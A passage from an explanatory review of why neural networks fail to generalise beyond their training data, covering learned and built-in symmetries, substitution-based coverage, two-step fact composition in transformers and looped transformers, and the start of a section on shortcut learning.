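Perin and Deny argue that this view is compatible with evidence that networks prefer simple solutions, even though "rotation does not matter" is a simple rule. They say that simplicity in such studies usually means smoothness, so that similar inputs get similar outputs. An upright 4 and an upside-down 4 are far apart as lists of pixels, and the upside-down 4 may be closer to a 6. A preference for smooth functions therefore does not favor giving the two 4s the same label.

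### When the symmetry is built in

The last row of the table represents a built-in symmetry. If the kernel treats a digit and its rotated copy as the same input, t is 1, so the power 1 − t is zero and its inverse is infinite. The error is then zero, even though the digits are at least as alike as in the first row.

Perin and Deny prove that this happens for convolutional networks with global average pooling when the symmetry is a sideways shift in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other. In their experiments, the error of such networks on a missing position was zero to numerical precision. A convolutional network with an ordinary, fully connected last layer had no such guarantee and did badly. When a digit shifts, the responses of the network's filters shift with it, but the last layer has separate weights for each position, so its output can change.

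The network with pooling made few errors on rotated digits, although nothing in its design accounts for rotation. Perin and Deny suspect that small patches of a rotated digit resemble patches of the original. Their explanation is supported by the fact that a version whose filters did not overlap misclassified some pairs of digits. The formula was least accurate for the network with pooling, so the theory does not fully explain that network's relative success.

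A larger limitation of the theory is that an infinitely wide network of this kind cannot change its kernel. It therefore cannot learn a new way of measuring similarity, and its failure to discover a symmetry is not very surprising. Fort and colleagues found in 2020 that the kernels of networks of ordinary width change rapidly in the first few passes through the data and become better suited to the task. The trained networks in the rotated-digit experiment could change their kernels in this way and still failed, so they are stronger evidence than the theory.

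That evidence comes from one simple dataset and a standard weight initialization. Perin and Deny accept that other datasets, deeper networks or different initializations might change the result. They also note that some methods that train on pairs of transformed images can partly extend 3D rotations to new kinds of object. Their conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries is broader than their experiments can establish.

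### A learner with an unhelpful symmetry

A network can also fail because it has a symmetry that the task does not. Suppose AA, CC and EE are good words in an invented language, and GA, EH and RA are bad ones. Most people would guess that YY is good and YZ is bad, even though they have seen neither Y nor Z. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) proved that a large class of learning algorithms cannot make this distinction.

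Let L(D, w) be the score that an algorithm gives to an input w after training on data D. Let τ be a transformation of the inputs, and let τ(D) be the same data with every input transformed and every rating left alone. The theorem has two conditions. The data must be unchanged by the transformation, so that τ(D) = D. The algorithm must be unchanged too, in the sense that transforming both the training data and the test input makes no difference to the score. The proof takes three lines:

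1. L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)), because τ(D) = D.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), because the algorithm is unchanged by τ.
3. Therefore L(D, τ(w)) = L(D, w).

In the invented language, let τ replace a Y in second place with Z, and vice versa, and leave all other words unchanged. If no training word has Y or Z in second place, τ does not change the training data. But it turns YY into YZ, so an algorithm that satisfies the second condition must give the two words the same score.

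Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, show that standard neural networks satisfy this condition for some encodings of the letters. In one-hot encoding, each letter in each place has its own input, as the digits did in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks. Swapping Y and Z in second place then exchanges two inputs, and exchanging those inputs' weights cancels the swap. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the exchanged weights are as likely as the original ones, and training proceeds the same way from either. A single network may happen to score YY above YZ, but the opposite is equally likely. By the same argument, a one-hot network trained on an addition table without the rows for 7 and 8 would have no systematic way to tell 7+3 from 8+3.

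Tupper and Shahriari tested the theorem with 24 good words, from AA to XX, and 48 bad ones. Over 40 repetitions, one-hot networks with a single hidden layer gave AA an average score of nearly 1 but gave YY and ZZ only about 0.3. Words such as YZ scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Adding second and third hidden layers made no real difference.

Other encodings can break the unhelpful symmetry. Brugiapaglia and colleagues compared three, each with 26 numbers per letter. The networks could not tell good new words from bad ones with one-hot codes, or when each letter had a random list of numbers at right angles to all the others. The second encoding failed because swapping two such lists preserves every length and angle, and the theorem extends to transformations of this kind. But when each letter switched on three of the 26 inputs, the networks scored YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY, although the separation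 was far from perfect. Here, Y usually shares active inputs with letters that occur in training. A network can learn from those letters that the two halves of a good word agree on a particular input, and this also applies to Y.

The theorem rules out success with some encodings, but networks can fail with encodings it does not cover. Tupper and Shahriari also tried random codes in which any combination of the 26 inputs could be active. Their networks scored YY and ZZ above 0.5, but they scored YZ and ZY just as high.

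Treating the two places alike is not always enough either. *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli, 2023) extended the result to graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points. In a graph with one point for each letter, such a network uses the same weights for both places, but with one-hot codes it still cannot generalise to letters absent from training. Sharing weights lets the network apply what it has learned about a letter in one place to the other, but it has learned nothing about a letter such as Y that was absent from training.

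Whether this failure means the algorithm is flawed depends on what the learner could know. Tupper and Shahriari say that in a related example the failure need not be a defect of the algorithm, since a few more varied words would break the symmetry of the data. With one-hot codes, a network cannot tell that the Y in first place and the Y in second place are the same letter, so it can learn from the 24 matching words only that 24 particular inputs go with 24 others. People see a clear rule in those words because they recognise the two letters as the same.

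### Copying odd numbers

In a similar problem from 1998, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained networks to copy a binary number from input to output. All the training numbers were even, so their last digit was always 0, and all the test numbers were odd. Marcus reported that people usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty, while standard networks do not.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran the task with five-digit numbers, 16 for training and 16 for testing. They compared two single-layer networks. In the first, every output digit had its own weights for every input digit. The second was convolutional and used the same weights at every position. Over 100 runs, both networks copied all the training numbers correctly. On odd numbers, the first network averaged 12% correct and the convolutional network 100%.

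Training never changed the unconstrained network's weights for the last input, because that input was always 0 during training. The convolutional network used the same weights at all five positions, so it could learn them from the other four, where 1s occurred. It can compute only some of the functions that the unconstrained network can, and it succeeded because of this restriction.

The 16 even numbers alone do not determine the rule, because they fit both "copy all five digits" and "copy the first four digits and write 0". People favour copying all five because they regard the five positions as places for the same kind of thing. Mitchell and Bowers point out that one could hide this structure by using different arbitrary symbols at each position and shuffling their order in the output. The correct output for "!h*7@" might then be "8j?:y". People would find it much harder to guess what happens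 to an unfamiliar symbol, which would put them in a position closer to the unconstrained network's.

Mitchell and Bowers also used convolution for a second task by Marcus and colleagues, in which a learner must tell sequences like "ga ti ga" from sequences like "ga ti ti" and then do the same with new words. Seven-month-old infants appear to manage this, and a network with shared weights could too, even though the training and test words had no active inputs in common. But the symmetry here is an exchange of words, not a shift between positions, so Mitchell and Bowers had to work out a different constraint for each task.

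### From common classes to rare ones

In the rotated-digit experiment, the network had to transfer an invariance from nine complete classes to one incomplete class. Many real datasets pose a similar problem, because a few classes have thousands of examples and most have only a handful. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) measured how well networks transfer invariances in this setting in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*

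They used images of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, the largest with 4,828 training images and the smallest with five. In one version, they rotated every image by a random angle. In another, they varied the background brightness, and in a third, they thickened or thinned the strokes. They then measured how much a trained classifier's probabilities changed when they transformed a new image again.

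For all three transformations, the classifiers were much less invariant on rare classes than on common ones. Showing the rare images more often during training reduced the difference but did not remove it. To check whether the rare classes had too few characters to learn from, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original images and varied only the number of transformed copies. The classifiers were still less invariant on classes with fewer copies. A network's invariance for a class depended largely on the variety of transformed examples in that class, as one would expect from Perin and Deny's theory.

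Zhou and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained a second network to generate transformed versions of an image without telling it the image's class, and used its output as extra training data for the rare classes. On images with varied backgrounds, this raised average accuracy across classes from 42.2% to 50.0%. On German traffic signs, where lighting and weather vary naturally, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 75.2%. The method did not improve accuracy on a much larger collection of 8,142 species. They did not try it on rotations because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned them.

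This result is evidence against the view that missing evidence alone explains the failure. The generator was trained on the same images as the classifier, and it produced sensible variations even for a class with five examples. The data therefore contained the information about backgrounds, but the ordinary classifier did not apply it to rare classes. However, the generator did so partly because Zhou and colleagues gave it a bias that the classifier lacked. They assumed that the transformation works the same way in every class, so they withheld the class labels from the generator.

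### Symmetries that transformers learn

More recent work suggests that ordinary networks can learn some symmetries well. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes, each given as a set of points. They used data augmentation, adding transformed copies of the training examples, and varied the number of copies.

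The transformers learned some symmetries far more easily than others. Shifts, rotations and changes of size needed few copies, although rotations needed more than the other two on a standard set of everyday objects. Combinations of these transformations were harder. Transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, were the hardest, and accuracy on them stayed lower even with many copies.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues then trained networks on small transformations and tested them on larger ones outside the training range. The transformers remained largely invariant. On rotations and reflections, they nearly matched PointNet, a network with modules that can learn to bring shapes into a standard orientation. DeepSets, a simpler design, did little better than random guessing on large shifts.

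The transformer succeeds with rotations because its attention mechanism can learn to score pairs of points in a way that rotation doesn't change. The score for two points is xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their coordinates and B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the ordinary inner product, which depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them. Rotating the whole shape changes neither. Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't affect attention, so B need not have exactly this form. In transformers trained with 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention patterns hardly changed when new shapes were rotated.

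These results weaken the general claim that conventional networks cannot learn a symmetry, but they do not directly contradict the rotated-digit experiment. Every class of shapes included transformed copies, so the network never had to transfer an invariance between classes. The inputs were also coordinates, and rotation preserves their inner products, while pixels have no equally convenient invariant. The symmetry was not built into the architecture, but one component could express it easily, and the order of difficulty suggests that this matters a great deal.

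### Unknown and partial symmetries

Critics can object that this explanation is useful only to someone who already knows the symmetry. A designer must know it to build it into the network, and usually to augment the data as well. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) acknowledges that most existing methods assume an explicitly known symmetry, although in many scientific problems nobody knows it beforehand.

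Several recent methods try to find symmetries in data. *MIRROR* (2026), which uses recordings of robots, converts a camera image into a compact code, applies a fixed linear transformation and converts the result back into an image. It handles the robot's actions in a similar way. Because the transformation is fixed, the designers still choose the kind of symmetry, and the network learns how it appears in the images. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) uses synthetic data and simulated physical systems whose symmetries are known exactly, and cautions that conclusions about real data must allow for noise and mistaken assumptions. These methods weaken the objection, but they have not yet shown that a learner can find an unfamiliar symmetry in ordinary data and use it to fill a gap.

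Many symmetries also hold only in part. King and colleagues give the example of a 6, which remains a 6 after a small rotation but becomes a 9 after half a turn. Similarly, because a tropical cyclone moves, its orientation helps predict whether it will strengthen. King and colleagues' networks therefore tolerate small transformations while remaining sensitive to large ones. *LieAugmenter* (2025), which learns its own augmentations, reports that a more faithful rotation symmetry can make a classifier confuse 6 and 9 more often. Children likewise have to unlearn mirror symmetry to tell apart letters that are reflections of each other, as Perin and Deny note.

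Real datasets also favour some orientations over others. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) measures this by training a classifier to tell original examples from randomly rotated copies. If all orientations were equally common, the classifier could do no better than 50% accuracy, but it scored far higher on both MNIST and QM9, a collection of small molecules. Orientation can therefore be informative in the training data, so a network can fail on unusual poses even when it has learned correctly from that data.

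A symmetry can fill a gap in the training data only if some transformation connects the missing inputs to ones in the data. Rotating a picture is one such transformation, and shifting x by a full period of a sine wave is another. The network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs had this repetition built in. In SCAN, swapping "jump" and "walk" in the commands, along with the corresponding actions, turns correct examples into other correct examples. Gordon and colleagues treated compositional generalisation in language as a symmetry of this kind in 2019. Addition is another simple case, because the order of the numbers does not affect the sum.

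Kepler's third law also has a symmetry. For a given star, a planet four times as far away takes eight times as long to complete an orbit. Taking logarithms turns this scaling into a shift, which a straight line preserves at any distance. An ordinary neural network is not guaranteed to preserve it, which may be why the network given the logarithms still did badly on distant planets.

Other gaps fit this account less easily. In COGS, moving "on the plate" from the object of a sentence to its subject resembles a symmetry, but a language need not have that symmetry. In the puzzles of Qi and colleagues, the difficulty comes from operations that interfere with one another, and no obvious transformation turns the training problems into the harder test problems. In such cases, anyone who blames a missing symmetry has to identify it and show that building it into the network closes the gap, as Mitchell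 and Bowers did for copying odd numbers.

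## The view that networks learn pattern matches they cannot reuse

In the copying task, the unconstrained network learned what to do with a 1 in four positions but could not apply this in the fifth. Some researchers think the same problem causes many other failures. In their view, a network learns which fragments of an input go with which results, but stores each match in a form that works only where training required it. Handling the inputs in the gap may then require only applying an already learned match in a new place.

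### Matching fragments of earlier computations

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for this view in *Faith and Fate*. They tested OpenAI's language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They drew each calculation as a graph, with arrows from each intermediate result to the results that depend on it. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the older GPT-3 solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Neither training on written-out steps nor training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off fixed this.

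Dziri and colleagues then found that parts of the test calculations had occurred in the training data much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that transformers reduce reasoning to "linearized subgraph matching", which means recognising familiar stretches of calculation instead of following a general procedure. The model's written-out steps also supported this conclusion. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size left out of training, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after steps with at least one error.

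This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A network that was slowly learning the real procedure would also do better on the parts it had practised most, and common sub-calculations may be easier than rare ones. The larger problems also required longer calculations, so they did not test recombination alone.

### Functional equivalence and coverage

Chang and colleagues gave pattern matching an exact definition that does not depend on any particular network. Their basic task has three input symbols and two steps. The first step turns the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate result, and the second combines that result with the third symbol:

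answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The learner sees only the inputs and the final answers. For example, suppose the training data are the filled cells of this table:

| First two symbols | Third symbol 1 | Third symbol 2 | Third symbol 3 | Third symbol 4 | Third symbol 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | red | blue | green | | |
| CD | red | blue | | | |
| EF | | | green | yellow | |

AB and CD give the same answers with 1 and with 2, so a learner might treat them as interchangeable and infer that CD3 is green, like AB3. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the data and give the same answer in all of them. AB and CD meet this condition for k = 2. AB and EF meet it only for k = 1, because the symbol 3 is the only context they share.

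In the substitution graph, every possible input is a point, and a line connects two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of the training data is the set of all inputs connected to a training example by some path in this graph. With k = 2, the coverage includes CD3 but not CD4. With k = 1, it also includes CD4, because the learner can swap CD for AB and then AB for EF, and EF4 is yellow. Column 5 is outside the coverage for every k, because any swap of the first two symbols leads to another empty cell, much as in the addition table with a missing row.

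Chang and colleagues used 50 symbols and filled in the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random. They made 70% of the entries in each table available for training, which allowed about 61,000 different inputs, and used 10,000 of these. They trained an eight-layer version of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, starting from random weights.

On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, even after 50,000 passes through the data. On the other test inputs, accuracy improved sooner and more reliably when more shared contexts supported the necessary swap. Inside the network, fragments with the same hidden result came to have similar activations, and this clustering was stronger where there was more support.

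One shared context was not enough in practice. With 5,000 training examples, every ordinary test input falls inside the coverage for k = 1, but the network needed about 20,000 to generalise fully within a reasonable time. Needing more than one shared context is not necessarily a defect, because unrelated fragments sometimes agree by chance. By a rough count, with 10,000 examples, about 21 fragments with the same hidden result as a typical fragment, and about 12 with a different one, agree with it in every context they share. Requiring two shared contexts keeps about eight of the genuine matches and almost none of the chance ones.

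### How the need for data grows

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner needs if it relies on substitution alone. With n symbols, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training examples must grow in proportion to n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

A rough argument explains the exponent above. There are n² pairs of first symbols and n possible hidden results, so about n fragments lead to each result. To be interchangeable, these fragments must all connect to one another. Suppose the training data contain a fraction p of the n³ possible inputs. Each fragment then appears in about pn contexts, and two fragments share about p²n of them. When p²n is small, the chance that two fragments share at least k contexts is roughly (p²n)^k. Every fragment needs at least one such partner among about n candidates, so n(p²n)^k must be about 1 or more. Solving for p and multiplying by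 n³ gives the required training set size, with the same exponent.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 for large k. With 50 to 200 symbols, Chang and colleagues measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data requirement by almost five. The exponent was 2.13 for a network with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. The exponent for Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, also fell within the predicted range.

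The close match with k = 2 is limited evidence, since the theorem allows any value from 2 to 2.5 for some choice of k. The comparison between network sizes is more informative. If larger networks had learned a better method than substitution, their need for data should have grown more slowly, but it did not.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results before its answer, slowed the growth. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to use it on a three-step version of the task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. With chain of thought, tasks with two, three and five steps had nearly the same exponent, presumably because each written step becomes a separate one-step problem.

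### When one symbol acts twice

Substitution works much less well when a symbol affects the answer in two ways. In another task, the second step receives the second symbol directly as well as the hidden result, so two fragments with the same hidden result are interchangeable only if they also have the same second symbol. With 50 symbols, a fragment has about 50 possible partners in the original task but only about one in this one.

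Chang and colleagues call this problem path ambiguity. Their GPT-2 network failed to generalise fully on this task even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs, and a network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. Accuracy reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but the network had formed a separate version of each hidden result for each possible second symbol, rather than one version it could use throughout.

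This is hard to call a mistake. Because the tables are random, one could rename the hidden results differently for each second symbol and adjust the second table to match without changing any answer. Training on the final answers therefore does not push the network to form a common version.

That defence no longer applies when the training data include the hidden results. Chain of thought raised accuracy on this task, but accuracy remained imperfect under conditions that made it perfect on the original task. The internal states still depended partly on the second symbol. Chang and colleagues suggest that the data still contained too little evidence that fragments with the same hidden result should lead to the same second step. They suspect that path ambiguity also contributes to language models' difficulty with planning, where one action can affect the outcome by several routes.

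### Random tables leave nothing to infer

No learner could do better than chance outside the coverage, because every test input there uses at least one table entry that never occurred in training. The entries are random, so the missing one cannot be inferred from the rest of the table, and all 50 values remain equally likely. The network's solution for these inputs is therefore under-evidenced. Its chance-level accuracy on them is not evidence about whether its algorithm is flawed, so it does not show that transformers can only match patterns.

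Chang and colleagues deliberately chose random tables so that substitution would be the only route to the right answer. Their experiments therefore isolate how well substitution works. To find out whether networks are limited to substitution, researchers need a task whose training data contain what the learner needs to reach the answer another way.

### Stored facts that a network cannot combine

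Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, created such a task from 40,000 random facts, 20 about each of 2,000 invented entities, like "Anna's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's home town is Lyon". An eight-layer transformer trained on all of them. In the main experiment it also trained on 273,600 two-step questions, such as "What is the home town of Anna's teacher?", which it had to answer without first naming Ben. The training questions used 38,000 of the facts. The other 2,000, the reserved facts, appeared in training only on their own, and the gap consisted of questions that combine two of them.

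The network had learned over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new questions about the ordinary facts had not exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on these questions was almost perfect, a clear case of grokking. Its accuracy on questions about the reserved facts was still zero after two million steps.

In this case, the training data contained the information needed to answer. Each answer follows from two facts that the network outputs correctly when tested on each separately, and the data include hundreds of thousands of examples of the rule for combining facts. A grue-like rule that combines the reserved facts differently would also fit the data, but it would be a strange rule to prefer.

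To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used two methods. The logit lens converts a network's internal state at some layer into the word it would produce if processing stopped there. Causal tracing replaces one internal state with the corresponding state from a different question, to see whether the answer changes. Together they revealed a circuit, meaning a path through the network that carries out the task:

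1. The lower layers look up Anna's teacher. By layer 5, the state at the word "teacher" represents Ben, who is called the bridge entity because he connects the two facts.
2. Meanwhile, the state at the words "home town" continues to represent that relation.
3. The layers above layer 5 combine the two states and look up Ben's home town.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the lower layers can store "Ben's home town is Lyon" without the upper layers having access to it. To use this fact as a second step, the network needs another copy in the upper layers. Training creates that copy only if the fact serves as the second step in some training question, and the reserved facts never do. When a question requires a reserved fact as its second step, the network still finds the right bridge entity, but the upper layers do not contain the fact.

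The same account helps to explain why the network took so long to generalise. Memorising every fact and every training question separately means storing 313,600 items, while the circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the more compact solution, and a stronger penalty sped up the switch to the circuit. But the penalty does not encourage second copies of the reserved facts, since these would take up storage without improving any training answer.

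Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the explanation more precisely by using reserved facts in only one of the two steps. Reserved facts eventually worked in the first step but not in the second, as the explanation predicts. They then trained only the upper layers further on the reserved facts, using the network's internal states as input instead of words. This training included no two-step questions, but it substantially improved accuracy on questions with a reserved fact in the second step. That is good evidence that the missing upper-layer copies had caused the failure.

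### Why comparison succeeds

Transformers can sometimes use facts that appeared only in isolation during training. In another task, Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes such as age, and asked questions like "Is Anna younger than Ben?" They again kept some facts, this time 10%, out of the training questions. After long training, the same kind of network answered questions about these facts correctly.

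Comparison differs because neither lookup depends on the other. The network can look up Anna's age and Ben's age at the same time, in the same lower layers, and compare them in the upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. Whether the network can use a reserved fact therefore depends on the layers in which the task requires it.

Addition resembles comparison in this respect, because a network can look up the values of both digits at once. Layer-bound storage is therefore an unlikely cause of failure on the missing row of the addition table. Giving the network a separate input for each digit in each place causes a similar problem, but between positions instead of layers.

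### Sharing weights across layers

If networks fail because each layer has its own store of facts, sharing weights between layers should help. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share the weights of the first four, the network began to answer questions about reserved facts, though it learned to do so much later than for ordinary facts.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied this remedy in more detail with looped transformers, which pass their input through the same block of layers several times. With a single pass through a four-layer block, the network never learned to combine reserved facts. With two passes, it learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds of training on the data, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as the two-pass version, stayed at zero accuracy, so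 depth alone was not the remedy.

Kohli and colleagues also found that, with more loops, networks could handle longer chains of facts than they were trained on, although too many loops made the answers worse again.

The remedy is not complete. Zhang and colleagues trained looped versions of two transformer designs, on invented symbols and on sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Accuracy was lowest when both facts were reserved:

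| Network and data | Both facts ordinary | Only first fact reserved | Only second fact reserved | Both facts reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama design, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 design, sentences | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama design, sentences | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies a cause of much of the remaining failure. It uses a harder test with two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The network trained on the facts of both worlds but on two-step questions from only one. A looped transformer answered 71.1% of new questions correctly in that world and 8.3% in the other.

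In both worlds, the network had found the bridge entity by the end of its first loop with a probability close to 1. The same weights could look up any single fact in one loop. But the vector that represented Ben after the first loop was quite different from the one that represents the word "Ben" when it enters the network. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was only about 0.3, so the second loop received Ben in an unfamiliar form.

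Fu and colleagues then mixed the standard vector for the bridge entity into the internal state, only at that position and between the two loops, without training the network further. With 10% of the vector mixed in, accuracy in the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With about half, accuracy was close to 100% in both worlds. They went on to design a looped transformer that does this mixing throughout, and it learned to answer almost all questions in both worlds.

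This is strong evidence that a network can have enough information and still fail because of its algorithm. The repair added no training data and did not change the weights. It did add the inductive bias that an intermediate result should have the same form as an input, but this is reasonable for a task in which the answer to one question becomes the subject of the next.

Some looped networks achieve a common form without such help. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) used chains of ten facts to test a network that Kohli and colleagues had released. They replaced the part of an internal state that represents an intermediate entity with the same part from another chain. If the other chain had reached the same entity by a different path, and the remaining steps were the same, the network kept its original answer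 in over 99.5% of cases. If the replacement represented a different entity, it could redirect both the later steps and the final answer. The network evidently used a representation of the entity that did not depend on the path taken to reach it.

### Whether the circuits accept new facts

People who have learned to combine facts can do the same with new facts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether transformers with shared weights can too. They took networks that had already learned to combine reserved facts and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old facts and two-step questions about the old ones.

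The networks could use a new fact as the first step of a question almost immediately. When the new fact was needed for the second step, they found the bridge entity but gave the wrong answer. To use new facts in the second step, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples involving those facts. So even with shared weights, the circuit did not work like a computer program that can read whatever is in memory. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found may explain why. Fine-tuning may attach a new fact to the standard vector for Ben, while the second step starts from a different vector.

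He and colleagues also found that networks can reach high accuracy in the gap without such a circuit. In one experiment, they added training questions that used the reserved facts, but only as the second step. Accuracy on the test questions rose late in training, as it does in grokking, but the logit lens did not show the right bridge entity in the middle layers. That result alone does not establish that the circuit was absent, because Chang and colleagues found that the logit lens can miss intermediate results that do not line up with the network's vocabulary. But the networks in this experiment also failed to combine new facts with old ones after fine-tuning, which supports the view that they had learned something less reusable.

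Scale has not removed the problem either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests general-purpose language models on simple two-step questions about birth years, without letting them write down the intermediate person. The ability to answer these questions begins to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. Even these models lose most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text accompany the question.

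### Circuits that networks do reuse

Other small transformers have learned operations they can apply in new contexts. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, 19 + b", with addition modulo 59. During training, the variables a and b never came first in a sum. They also left out about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, whether the numbers appeared directly or through variables.

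The network solved 99.6% of the problems that put a variable in a new position and 99.4% of those that used a missing pair of numbers. Its attention layers first find the value of each variable and move it to the end of the problem. One module then adds the two values. When b is 17, this module receives almost the same input for b + 19 as for 17 + 19, so moving b to a new position does not give the module a new kind of sum. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the adding circuit, it was correct for 99.94% of all pairs of numbers.

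A variable that never comes first only partly resembles the 7 in the addition table's missing row, because every number did appear in both positions during training. The experiment shows that the network reuses addition once it has found the values, but not that it could add a number it had never seen in the first position. The reuse also depended on the data. The network needed to see at least a quarter of all number pairs to generalise to the rest, and sums of two variables had to be at least a fifth as common as sums of two plain numbers.

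*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) reports finding a reusable circuit for rearranging symbols in a neural network. Each problem defines its own small language. One might define B as blue, D as pink, and "B S D" as "pink blue pink". The network has to work out that S means writing the third symbol's color, then the first's, then the third's again, and apply this rule to other symbols. The network solved 94% of 2,000 new problems.

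The network solves these problems by representing an item's position separately from its identity. It translates the example into a pattern of positions (third, first, third) and then fills them with the items from the new question. Tang and colleagues confirmed this by editing the network's internal activations, which changed its output in the ways they predicted. The network was trained by meta-learning, in which the definitions change with every problem, so memorising what a symbol means would not have helped. But the test problems were new combinations from the same random process as the training problems, so they did not form a gap in the strict sense.

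Like the circuit for comparison, these circuits first bring different inputs into a common form and then apply a single operation to them. In the two-step questions, an ordinary transformer has to perform the same lookup at two depths, and its design provides no common place to do it.

### Substitution, properties and shared operators

Chang and colleagues distinguish three ways a learner can generalise on such tasks. It can substitute fragments that have behaved alike, which works only inside the coverage. It can use a property of a function, such as order not mattering in addition. Or it can apply a shared operator wherever the task calls for it. They present this as a first sketch, and many real tasks allow a mixture of all three. In the missing row of the addition table, substitution fills no cells, the order property fills nine, and a shared value for 7 fills all ten.

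Using a property of a function is often the same as using a symmetry. A learner that relies on substitution needs separate evidence for each pair of fragments, while a symmetry also applies to inputs for which the learner has no such evidence. The networks in Perin and Deny's kernel theory had a limitation similar to that of substitution, although they relied on how alike two images looked, not on whether the images had behaved alike. Chang and colleagues also use the limits of substitution to explain the reversal curse, a language model's failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B", since swapping fragments of the first statement cannot produce the second.

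Shared operators are closely related to symmetries too. Convolution shares weights across positions, and a looped transformer shares them across the steps of a computation. But shared weights produce the same behaviour in two places only if the inputs have the same form in both. In Mitchell and Bowers' copying task, sharing weights was enough because a 1 looked the same in every position. This condition did not always hold in the two-step questions, where Ben could be represented differently as an intermediate result than as an input.

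A shared operator assumes that both steps follow the same rule, which can be wrong. In the random-table experiments, the two steps use unrelated tables, so a learner that used one table for both would make mistakes. The assumption is correct in Wang and colleagues' invented world, where Ben's home town is the same whether a question begins with Ben or reaches him through Anna. People would make that assumption automatically.

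Overcoming the failure on "jump" in SCAN also takes more than substitution. The commands "jump" and "walk" never produce the same actions, so they are not functionally equivalent, however many other verbs the training data contain. A learner could instead use the symmetry between the two verbs, or learn one operation for "twice" and apply it to any verb's action.

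## The view that training favours shortcuts over the intended rule

In the two-step questions, an ordinary transformer had learned a fact but stored it where the second step could not access it. The shortcut explanation concerns a different failure, in which the network could learn a feature that gives the right answer both in training and under the shift, but training leads it to rely on a shortcut instead.

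### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under the term "shortcut learning". One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. Other networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach.

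Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. A fully connected network classified new pictures with the same placement well, but it did no better than chance once position no longer revealed the answer. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues say that the training pictures do not show which rule people intended, and that a convolutional network's design would keep it from using position.

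Two earlier explanations already cover this example, since the training data did not determine the rule and the network lacked a symmetry. The shortcut explanation adds something only if the training data give some reason to prefer the reliable feature and the network still relies on the shortcut. It also requires an identifiable shortcut, and neither the "jump" commands in SCAN nor the plain addition table has an obvious one.

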